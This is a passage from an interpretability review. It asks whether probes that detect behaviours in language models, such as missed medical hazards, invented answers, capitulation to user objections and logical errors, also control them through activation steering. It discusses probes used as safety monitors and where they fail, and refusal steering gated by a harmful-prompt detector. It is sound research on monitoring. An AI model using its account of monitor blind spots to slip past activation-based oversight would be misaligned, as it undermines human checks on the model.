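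The paper's most important omission is the number of false alarms. It reports no results for the 256 benign cases under any of the four interventions. The vector points from hazards that Qwen missed towards hazards that it flagged, so adding it might make Qwen recommend urgent care more often whether or not a case is hazardous. Before steering, Qwen left 216 of the benign cases unflagged. If steering turned these into alarms at the same 24% rate at which it corrected misses, it would add about 52 false alarms while detecting 15 more hazards. Lowering the threshold for an alarm could produce the same result without making the model any better at telling hazards from benign cases.

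### Similar results on exam questions

Basu and colleagues conclude that current interpretability methods do not reliably correct errors, and that regulators should require evidence that a method does so. They also suggest that there may be a fundamental limit on steering a model while it runs. The best result left 76% of the recorded misses uncorrected, but the experiments are a narrow basis for a claim about fundamental limits. They used an SAE the team trained itself, a model that could barely triage before any intervention, and two nearly identical vectors.

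The closest thing to a replication uses exam questions instead of patient messages. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and tried to correct the failed attempts. None of the 29 steering set-ups, tested on up to 1,273 questions, reliably improved accuracy. The same code did steer refusals, so a broken implementation is unlikely to explain the failure. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers but did not make them better.

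Projecting out the direction associated with these failures corrected 131 answers and broke 177, a net loss of 3.6 percentage points. Projecting out ten random directions changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. Liu attributes the loss to the direction's overlap with others the model needs to answer correctly. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations corrected 140 answers and broke 104, so fixed directions may be part of the problem.

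This supports the general conclusion of the triage study, but the decoding was much weaker. Liu's main probe identified this type of failure with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common label. Steering with a vector from such data is a weaker test of whether strong decoding leads to control. A separate probe distinguished correct answers from this type of error with 81.5% accuracy, but steering still produced no significant gain.

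### Using the probe as a monitor

If a probe can recognize hazards that the model's answers miss, it can be used without steering. Basu and colleagues suggest running it as an independent safety monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This is sensible, since a monitor needs only the decoding claim to be true. But using the probe this way makes the confounding more serious, because a probe that had partly learned to recognize physician-written vignettes could miss hazards in the real messages it would monitor.

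Liu tried a related use, withholding answers based on a probe's scores. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe scored as most reliable raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model ten times and taking the majority answer gave 72.7% accuracy on all questions, but took ten times the compute. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.716 on held-out data resembling its training data to 0.610 on the test set, which had different sampling settings and a different share of correct answers.

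Monitors that don't read activations are an obvious alternative. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best model recognized emergencies with an AUROC of 0.87 from information available early in a symptom assessment. At a 5% error margin, it could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users. Its AUROC and the probe's 0.982 come from different cases, so they don't show which would make the better monitor. A fair test would run both on the same real messages, with far more than 12 hazards, and count the false alarms.

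In the triage study, decoding passes for the physician-written cases, although their wording may explain much of the result. It is unproven for real messages. The researchers chose layers and features by association, so localization was not tested. Steering fails for Steerling's concepts and is inconclusive for the SAE features. It passes only provisionally for the separator vector, because the result came at high strength and on the cases used to build the vector. The off-target check fails for concept steering, which caused more missed emergencies than it corrected. The check is incomplete for the separator vector because its false alarms are unknown.

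## Invented answers about things that do not exist: the detecting direction does not control

In the triage study, a probe appeared to recognize emergencies almost perfectly, but the mix of sources made it unclear what the probe had detected. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler failure, in which a language model invents answers about things that do not exist. Asked for the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country, Google's Gemma 2 2B often names one. The researchers could perfectly distinguish invented things from real ones using the model's activations. They then measured the angle between the direction that detects an invented thing and the direction that makes the model refuse to answer.

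They express the angle as a cosine, the inner product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

### JSON formatting as the control case

When Gemma writes JSON, a plain-text data format, it always wraps the output in a code fence, a line of three backticks before and after. Galeone and colleagues took the unembedding vector for "{", the character that opens clean JSON, and subtracted the fence's vector from it. Readings along this direction separate fenced from clean output. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 with α = 3.5 removed the fence from every answer, and the JSON stayed valid and correct. Below α = 2.5 the fence always remained. None of 100 random directions had any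 effect.

The result shows that the steering code works, but it is weak evidence that a direction that detects something normally also controls it. This direction separates the two tokens in the unembedding, so near the last layer the projection onto it is roughly the difference between their logits. It should therefore both predict the next token and, when used for steering, change it. The direction the researchers derived from activations, by comparing fenced with clean runs, was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

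### Detecting invented names

For detection, Galeone and colleagues used 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated them with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards. They also built two detecting directions. One was the difference between the mean activations for invented and real things. For the other, they picked words by hand and subtracted the unembedding vectors of words that open a confident answer ("The", "Paris") from those of words that open a cautious one ("Unfortunately", "There"). They built the refusal direction the same way, from words such as "cannot" and "Yes".

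| What they pushed | Cosine with refusal direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.06 | Fewer refusals, more invented answers |
| Hand-picked detecting direction | 0.12 | Invented answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| SAE feature for unknown names, up to 50 times its strength | not reported | No change in refusals |

A cosine of 0.12 is an angle of about 83 degrees. "Failed control" describes the difference of means and the SAE feature well, but the hand-picked direction partly controlled the behaviour.

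The difference of means may have backfired because it compares kinds of question instead of kinds of behaviour. Gemma makes up answers to most questions about invented things, so pushing its activations further towards "invented" does not necessarily push them towards refusal. A fairer test would compare questions about invented things that Gemma refused to answer with those it answered.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. It may partly have learned to recognize odd names, because all the names in the detection set were obviously invented. Invented names tend to break into unusual tokens, and the length of a name's input embedding (its vector before any layer has acted) alone separates invented from real names with 83% accuracy. A classifier that used the whole embedding might do better.

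Galeone and colleagues reply that the output of one attention head also separates obscure real things from well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. They describe the two groups as matched on the surface and conclude that the model encodes how much information it has about something. This is a good argument that the head isn't just detecting made-up spellings, but it could still be detecting rare names, since obscure names are also rare in training text. Testing whether input embeddings alone could separate the two groups would have helped.

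*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) includes such a control. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and compared them with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe was 16.3 percentage points more accurate. The activations therefore contained information about the coming refusal that those classifiers could not extract from the question.

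### Why many directions detect equally well

In the earlier toy model, activations a and b were perpendicular directions that both predicted the answer perfectly, although only b affected it. Any mixture of the two with positive weights would have detected the answer just as well. An invented name changes many of Gemma's activations, so many directions can separate invented names from real ones. Galeone and colleagues built two detecting directions that both had AUROCs close to 1, but the cosine similarity between them was only 0.11.

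Noise can also make the best detector differ from the best steering direction. Suppose the activations are (c + 3n, n), where c is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

- The difference of means points along (1, 0). Reading along it gives c + 3n, with an AUROC of only about 0.68.
- The best probe is (1, −3). It gives (c + 3n) − 3n = c, with an AUROC of 1.

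If only the first activation affects the output, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) moves the output by 1. A push of the same length along the probe direction moves it by only 0.32, because most of the push goes into the second activation, which the probe uses to cancel noise.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the difference of means. To compare them fairly, they set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Yet on truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. On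 sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

A probe direction can also mix features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* split a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

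### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues rejected using the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions to predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. When they took the detecting direction from activations, its cosine with the controlling direction was near chance for both JSON formatting and invented answers, although JSON formatting was easy to steer. The two directions had appeared to match for JSON because the same vector was used for both. Many directions also detect equally well, so there is no single angle to measure.

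They suggest testing instead whether the controlling direction also detects the behaviour. The JSON direction does, with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction separates invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is plausible but is based on only two behaviours.

Kazei's results on Qwen3-1.7B support rejecting the cosine between two directions as a test of whether they control the same behaviour. He found three directions for refusal: one from a probe, one from an SAE feature, and one he optimized directly to produce refusal openings. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each made most wrong answers open like a refusal.

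Galeone and colleagues nevertheless regard the cosine as a stable sign of the gap between detection and control. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, barely changed the cosine in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.1197 to 0.1200. But the models behaved very differently. Llama refused every question about invented things, while Gemma 2 2B answered about 70% of them.

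The choice of words may explain much of this stability. The lists behind the two directions have three tokens in common:

| Token | Detecting direction | Refusal direction | Contribution to inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1/5 | +1/4 | +1/20 |
| The | −1/5 | −1/4 | +1/20 |
| It | +1/5 | −1/4 | −1/20 |

If the vectors of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, the inner product would be 0.05. The directions would have lengths of √0.4 and √0.5, giving a cosine of 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11. This is close to the measured 0.12, although real token vectors are not exactly perpendicular and the paper does not make this calculation. The researchers argue that an artefact of token choice would not recur across models with different vocabularies. But they used the same lists for every model, so the overlap would recur.

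### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues then tried to bridge the gap by rotating the hand-picked detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

d_rot = cos 15° · d_det + sin 15° · d_⊥ ≈ 0.97 d_det + 0.26 d_⊥

Here d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to d_det, rescaled to length 1. The rotation raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. They tested the rotated direction at α = 15 on 115 new questions.

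| Questions | No steering | With rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 25 easy, about real things | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure, about real things | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 about real things that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Steering caused one false refusal among the 55 real questions, or 1.8%. With so few questions, the true rate could be almost 10%.

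Steering clearly increased refusals, but it is uncertain whether the rotation contributed, because the test on 115 questions compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a smaller trial on 20 invented things, Gemma refused to answer about 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detecting direction, 18 with the 15-degree rotation and 16 with d_⊥ alone. The differences between the three directions are too small to justify choosing any particular angle.

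### Successful steering in the same model

Two other studies steered Gemma 2 2B towards refusal using directions found by detection. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for SAE features that were active on unknown players, films, cities and songs but not on known ones. They chose the feature that best separated the two groups across all four types, without considering its effect on answers. Boosting it made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, far more than boosting random features did. Removing its direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, so the direction also passed a necessity test.

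This is the opposite of what Galeone and colleagues found with their SAE feature, which was at layer 22. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, the features that best separated known from unknown things were in the middle layers, from around layer 9. There, the "unknown" feature reduced the attention of later heads that retrieve facts about the named thing. Much of that retrieval has probably finished by layer 22, so Galeone and colleagues' intervention may have failed because of the layer they chose. Ferrando and colleagues also steered very strongly, with a vector about twice the length of the residual stream, and this made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

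Kazei used a gentler push and built his direction from behaviour, by contrasting refusals with wrong answers. A push about a third as long as Gemma's residual stream turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7% for two random directions. A push about nine tenths as long as the residual stream turned 40% into refusals, but random directions then turned up to 20%.

On Qwen3-1.7B, a similar push made 97% of wrong answers open like a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, produced about as many refusals. Under the push, only 57% of originally correct answers stayed correct.

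### Refusing is easier than correcting

A model can refuse any question, but it can correct an invented answer only if it has learned the fact. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested correction on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. The researchers took the difference between mean activations for right and wrong answers and added it at several strengths, at one layer and at the last token before the answer. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

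That result is hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes, so a direction that turned every invention into "I don't know" would also have scored zero. The success rate stayed at zero even when they sampled tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, although resampling alone should correct an occasional answer. They describe no positive control that could rule out a broken intervention. Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs from 0.583 to 0.726. In the five larger models, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better detector than the probe, with a score of 0.761 against 0.660 for Pythia-6.9B.

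Sadeghi and Becker measured refusal and correction separately. They steered towards "unknown" on 4,000 trivia questions and sorted the wrong answers by whether the model repeated them when asked again. Steering made the three models decline an additional 18 to 44% of the questions on which they had wavered, but only 2 to 5% of those on which they had confidently repeated the same error. Among wrong answers that the model got right in at least one of five further attempts, steering corrected 3 to 11%, while a random direction corrected 6 to 9%. Steering could therefore make an uncertain model decline, but it did not clearly help the model retrieve facts.

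Steering also failed in Liu's study of medical exam questions. A missing fact cannot explain this failure, since the model usually answered the questions correctly. One set-up, which used a direction common to several kinds of error, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. About 88% of the squared length of his error vector lay along that common direction, compared with 0.1% for a refusal vector that steered successfully. He takes this as further evidence that the error direction overlaps with other directions the model needs. A probe's confidence on a question was unrelated to the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

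Liu's probe was more useful for abstention, or withholding unreliable answers. On test questions it had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty measures taken from a single answer. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but that prompt lowered accuracy. Roy and colleagues propose a related use, flagging a question before the model writes anything, when output confidence is not yet available. Their signal at that point was weak, with an AUROC of 0.663 in the model where it was clearest.

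### Weak probes as a rival explanation

Many failed steering experiments may have started from poor directions. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) argue this about capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one because the user objects. They tested eight models with 568 trivia questions and several kinds of objection, such as "Are you certain about that?" For each question, they subtracted the mean activations when the model held firm from the mean when it gave in. They averaged these differences across questions and measured the AUROC on held-out questions.

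Before collecting data, they required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that was also clearly above the result for shuffled labels. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. They then projected the direction out of every layer in three models and counted how many answers flipped on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
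| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (pass) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, reducing flips by about a quarter. Even the direction at 0.632 had beaten shuffled labels, so statistical significance alone would have poorly predicted which directions had an effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction has a causal effect.

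Three models are too few to establish that. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so its result is inconclusive. The interval for Llama excludes such a reduction, but 13% of Llama's answers in that experiment degenerated into repetition, both with and without the ablation. The plan required an ablation in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, whose direction scored 0.720, but the researchers postponed it to save money. They also did not ablate a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B, which would have been the most direct control for its positive result.

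Weak probes could explain much of the failure in Roy and colleagues' study and in Liu's, where the main probe had an AUROC of 0.672. But weak probes cannot explain the results for invented names, where detection was perfect, or Sadeghi and Becker's results, where directions with lower AUROCs steered truthfulness better. A low AUROC is a reason to doubt a steering experiment that found no effect, but a high AUROC does not show that the direction will steer.

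In the study of invented answers, decoding passes for obviously invented names, although the probe may be detecting how rare a name is. Localization fails for the one group of neurons tested, since ablating 500 of them at layer 15 changed nothing. Steering fails for the difference of means and the SAE feature, and partly passes for the hand-picked and rotated directions. The off-target check passes provisionally for the rotated direction, with one false refusal in 55 real questions, but Galeone and colleagues did not test the direction's effect on unrelated tasks.

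## Steering that works without the expected internal evidence

The direction that best detected invented names had little effect on Gemma's answers. Conversely, some vectors steer a model reliably even though the logit lens shows no trace of the right answer in the model's activations. Others change behaviour for reasons other than those their names suggest.

### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", most models write "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. A function vector is meant to get the model to perform such a task on a prompt that has no examples. The original method, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), uses a form of activation patching to find the attention heads that do most to restore the right answer (ten in GPT-J) and builds the vector from their outputs.

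Mohammed Suhail Nadaf used a simpler method in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. For each task, Nadaf saved the residual stream at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 that only posed the question. The function vector is the difference between the means of these two sets. Adding a multiple of it at the last token of a new prompt should make the model perform the task.

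Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, plural or first letter, or naming a country's capital, on the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 task-model pairs. Steering passed for a pair if the steered model's accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength. Decoding passed if, at some layer, the right answer's token was among the logit lens's top ten for more than 10% of the unsteered prompts. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever decoding failed.

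| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The three pairs that were decodable but not steerable all came from Mistral. In the most extreme of the ten pairs that were steerable but not decodable, steering made the chat version of Llama name a word's first letter with 96% accuracy, while the lens decoded the letter for only 4.7% of prompts.

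The exact counts are uncertain. The paper includes naming a word's category in base Llama among the ten pairs, even though its mean steering accuracy of 8.5% is below the pass mark, and a later check starts from 14 such pairs. The steering seems reliable, because vectors built from one wording of a task usually worked on other wordings. In base Llama, accuracy on opposites was 74% whether or not the wording changed, though accuracy on translation into Spanish fell from 83% to 66% when it did.

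### What the logit lens misses

Because the lens misses information that is not in the last layer's format, Nadaf also tried two stronger readers. A tuned lens, which learns to rescale and shift each layer's activations before applying the unembedding, recovered the answer in only 1 of the 14 pairs. A small neural network with one hidden layer recovered 5 of the 10. For first letters in the chat version of Gemma, the network found 91% of answers, compared with 8% for the original lens and 35% for a network trained on shuffled labels.

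The paper describes the other five pairs as invisible to every decoder, but three of these results are inconclusive. They concern the colours of objects, and there are so few colours that a network trained on shuffled labels had the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time, and at least as often as the real network. A control score that close to 100% leaves almost no room for a real signal to show. That leaves only two of the 72 pairs, first letters in base Llama and synonyms in the chat version of Mistral.

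The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap. The lens test checks for one particular next token, while a steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test even though its next token was "the".

In base Llama, steering towards capitals reached an accuracy of up to 88%, but the logit lens detected the capital for at most 7.8% of steered prompts at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token scores, so it would have shown "Paris" if that had been the steered model's next token. Unless the readings left out the last layer or used weaker steering, the answer must have come later in the text, or the test checked for the wrong token, such as "Paris" without its leading space. Nadaf's suggestion that the vectors work through routes the unembedding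 can't decode, such as redirected attention, could hold for the middle layers but not for the last one. In the chat version of Mistral, the lens did detect the effect of steering, and its score for object colours rose from 1% to 92%.

Steering could work even if the lens really cannot decode the answer beforehand. Suppose a late layer computes t·x, where x encodes the capital of the country in the prompt and t is 1 if the task is to name capitals and 0 otherwise. If the prompt contains no examples, t is 0, so the product is 0 and the lens cannot decode the capital. Adding a vector that raises t to 1 produces the right capital for every country, even though the vector contains no information about any of them.

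Several results fit this picture of a vector that carries a task instead of an answer. For capitals in the chat version of Llama, the vectors worked best at around layer 5, but the lens could first read answers at around layer 30. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors themselves, even those with over 90% steering accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "oman". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) similarly reports that a vector from layer 10 of a base model made the reasoning-trained version backtrack (write "Wait" and reconsider), although the vector did not decode to such words. Vectors from later layers did decode to them but steered less well.

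### Where the lens does predict steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It measured how often the logit lens ranked the right answer first at its best layer, for 24 families of questions with two kinds of answer each. In five models, this accuracy correlated closely with how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). In Gemma 2 2B, steering London prompts towards "Paris" worked at layer 22, where the lens recovered some answers, but not at layer 13, where it recovered none. A trained probe was a poor guide to where steering would work, because its accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

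The two studies steer towards different things. Billa's vector is the mean over prompts whose answer is the target word minus the mean over the rest, so it pushes the model towards a token, which is what the lens measures. A function vector supplies a task, and the model must still compute the token. Part of Billa's correlation comes from families in which both the lens and steering scored about zero. Without those families, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in the larger ones.

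Billa advises against difference-of-means steering if the lens's accuracy stays below 5% at every layer. That rule, if applied to function vectors, would have excluded the most extreme case above, first letters in the chat version of Llama. Across Nadaf's data, steering worked in 58 of the 61 pairs that passed the lens test (95%) and in 10 of the 11 that failed it (91%). The lens test was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a function vector would work. Requiring successful decoding first would have rejected those ten working vectors and kept the three that failed to steer.

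### Testing a vector against its rival

A successful steering experiment shows that a vector has an effect, but not which concept the vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique vector, because many vectors have indistinguishable effects. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Such a vector can make the model perform a task without being its general representation of the concept.

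The competing-target test, which Xu and Sun devised for their Kantian and utilitarian vectors, checks the name directly. It compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival target:

specificity = (target's score with its own vector) − (target's score with the rival's vector)

Suppose unsteered answers score 0.40 for Kantian reasoning, a random vector leaves the score unchanged, the Kantian vector raises it to 0.60, and the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.59. The Kantian vector outperforms the random vector by 0.20, but its specificity is only 0.01, so nearly all of the gain comes from something the Kantian and utilitarian vectors have in common.

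Xu and Sun built their vectors from 64 moral dilemmas by contrasting an instruction that defined a framework with a neutral request for a decision and reasons. They then tested the vectors on 32 new dilemmas. The table gives the results for the main recipe at the highest strength in the main experiment. The margin of 1/12 is about 0.083.

| Model | Separation by instructions | Separation by vectors (95% upper bound) | Word-for-word identical answers |
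|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 (0.035) | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 (0.028) | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 (0.012) | 33% |

The identical answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the scoring model. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, which suggests that the steering was too weak to have an effect.

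The vectors behaved alike because most of each vector was shared. Any two vectors can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is what they share and d is what separates them. If they have equal length and a cosine of c, d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosines here were 0.85 to 0.90, so d's share was the 5 to 8% mentioned earlier. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice their natural length they separated the tones by 0.22 to 0.28.

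Steering along d alone was only a partial remedy. At its natural length, d had about a tenth of the effect of the instructions, no more than a random vector did. At four times that length, it had 19 to 43% of the instructions' effect, compared with at most 13% for a random vector.

The ethical vectors are not a clean example of steering that works for the wrong reason, because they were also weak on new dilemmas. Three settings had gained about 0.1 on the dilemmas used for tuning, but all three did worse on the first set of new ones. The scores are also noisy. On Kantian reasoning, the scores from two scoring models correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), although both models scored the vectors below the margin.

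### A repair that was a push towards one label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied steering that appeared to succeed completely. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B to classify whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model almost always output "entailment".

| Given | Proposed conclusion | Expected label | Accuracy |
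|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | entailment | 99.7% |
| A is taller than B, and B than C | A is taller than C | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | contradiction | 0% |
| A is next to B, and B is next to C | A is next to C | contradiction | 0% |

(The last label is doubtful, since three people at a round table all sit next to each other.)

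The steering vector was the mean activation at layer 13 of 16 on contradictions the model got right with examples, minus the mean on contradictions it got wrong. Adding it only to questions of the two failing types raised accuracy on them to 100% and did not affect other questions. But the answer to every question of those types is "contradiction", so a program that always wrote "contradiction" would do equally well on them.

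The cross-rule transfer test applies the same vector to rules that the model already handles. On 500 questions of the first two types, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. A check on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, could not have found this, because their answers don't use the two labels. The result was similar for sentences from MNLI, a standard benchmark with more natural text, where a vector built from the model's failures lowered accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on the types of question the model had been good at.

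Two further experiments support the explanation that the vector favours a label. Adding 3 to the label's logit without changing the activations gave the same accuracy as steering, both on the failing types and on three other reasoning benchmarks. Steering only at the token where the model writes its label also produced the full improvement, while steering only during its written-out reasoning produced none. The vector favours a label because Yuan and Vlachos built it from successes that all ended in "contradiction" and failures that all ended in "entailment", so the difference of means included the difference between the two words.

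The paper contradicts itself about steering strength. According to its text, no strength repaired contradictions without breaking entailments. According to its table of strengths, α from 0.25 to 1.0 gave 100% accuracy on the benchmark without restricting steering to the failing types, and accuracy collapsed only at 1.5, the strength used in the test. A constant push toward "contradiction" can produce either result, depending on its size. Suppose "entailment" leads by 5 logits on real entailments and by 1 on contradictions. Subtracting 3 changes the leads to 2 and −2, so every answer is right. Subtracting 6 changes them to −1 and −5, so every answer is "contradiction". If the table is correct, the model already distinguished the two kinds of question, and a weaker push would have corrected its threshold, which would be a real improvement but not a repair of its reasoning.

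Making particular words more likely can be useful in other settings too. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve a model's reasoning and recovered much of the gain from full retraining. The vector at the last layer mainly made the answer more likely to open with words such as "To" and "Step", which may help by leading the model into a worked solution.

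### A "correct answer" vector that favours wrong answers

Correctness raises the same difficulty, because models usually find correct answers more probable than wrong ones. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated correctness from probability by sorting questions according to which answer the model initially preferred. They built a vector for Gemma-3-4B from the difference between its activations on correct and wrong answers, and applied it to multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. The vector strengthened the model's initial preference whether that answer was correct or wrong, so using it to correct errors would instead reinforce them.

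Probes for correctness have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues trained such probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the more probable answer in each pair as the positive example. On science questions, one of these probes for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability. Its training data contained no correct answers, so its success must come from the overlap between the model's preferences and the truth. The steering result comes from one small model and measures shifts in probability instead of finished answers.

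Giving a steering vector the wrong name may do no harm if someone needs only the tested effect. It matters when the vector is applied to new inputs, because people use the name to predict what it will do there. Someone who thinks the vector "detects contradictions" would expect the model to keep answering correctly on entailments, while someone who thinks it "favours the word contradiction" would expect those answers to become wrong. Successful steering alone cannot show which name is right. Researchers can tell by comparing the vector with a rival vector and a plain logit bias, and by testing it on questions that the model already answers correctly.

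Function vectors steer successfully in 68 of 72 pairs, by the paper's count. Decoding with the logit lens fails in ten of these, but a stronger probe recovers five and is inconclusive for three. Localization in the unsteered model and effects on other tasks were not tested. The ethical vectors fail to steer on new dilemmas and also fail the specificity test, while decoding and localization were not tested. The contradiction vector steers successfully on the questions it was built for but fails the off-target check at the strength tested. Yuan and Vlachos did not test whether contradiction itself is decodable or which components produce the error.

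## Steering switched on by a detector: one failure and one success

Many of the vectors in the earlier cases corrected some wrong answers but broke right ones as well. A common remedy is a gate, a detector that decides case by case whether to steer:

h′ = h + gαv

where g is 1 if the detector's score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one to make refusals selective. They measured how closely a prompt's activations aligned with a vector for harmful requests, and added a refusal vector only if the alignment passed a threshold. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 0 to 2.2%. Without the gate, the refusal vector made models refuse harmless prompts too. There are also finer versions of the idea. Some methods scale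 the push by a probe's output, and *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each dimension of the activations.

Gates usually weaken the intended effect somewhat. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), an ungated method scored 68.1 on its target in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.3 on a test of retained ability. With a gate, the scores were 63.6 and 47.7.

The result then depends heavily on the detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and steering corrects half of the wrong outputs it is applied to but makes 40% of the right ones wrong.

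| Gate | Wrong outputs steered | Right outputs steered | Corrected | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 50 | 360 | −310 |
| Fires on 80% of wrong and 5% of right outputs | 80 | 45 | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| Fires on 0% of wrong and 5% of right outputs | 0 | 45 | 0 | 18 | −18 |

A probe that only raises an alarm can leave the decision to a person, but a gate that switches steering on changes the output directly. Its threshold must therefore work on the inputs it receives in use.

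### A small model misled by correlations

The gate in Xun (2026), *Located but Not Releasable*, failed in the way the last row describes. The study used a transformer from Xun's earlier paper, *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), with 25.7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. Each prompt describes an artificial world with a few variables, and the model must predict Y if someone sets X to a given value. The model receives observational records, which list values as they occur naturally, and experimental records, which list values after someone has set X.

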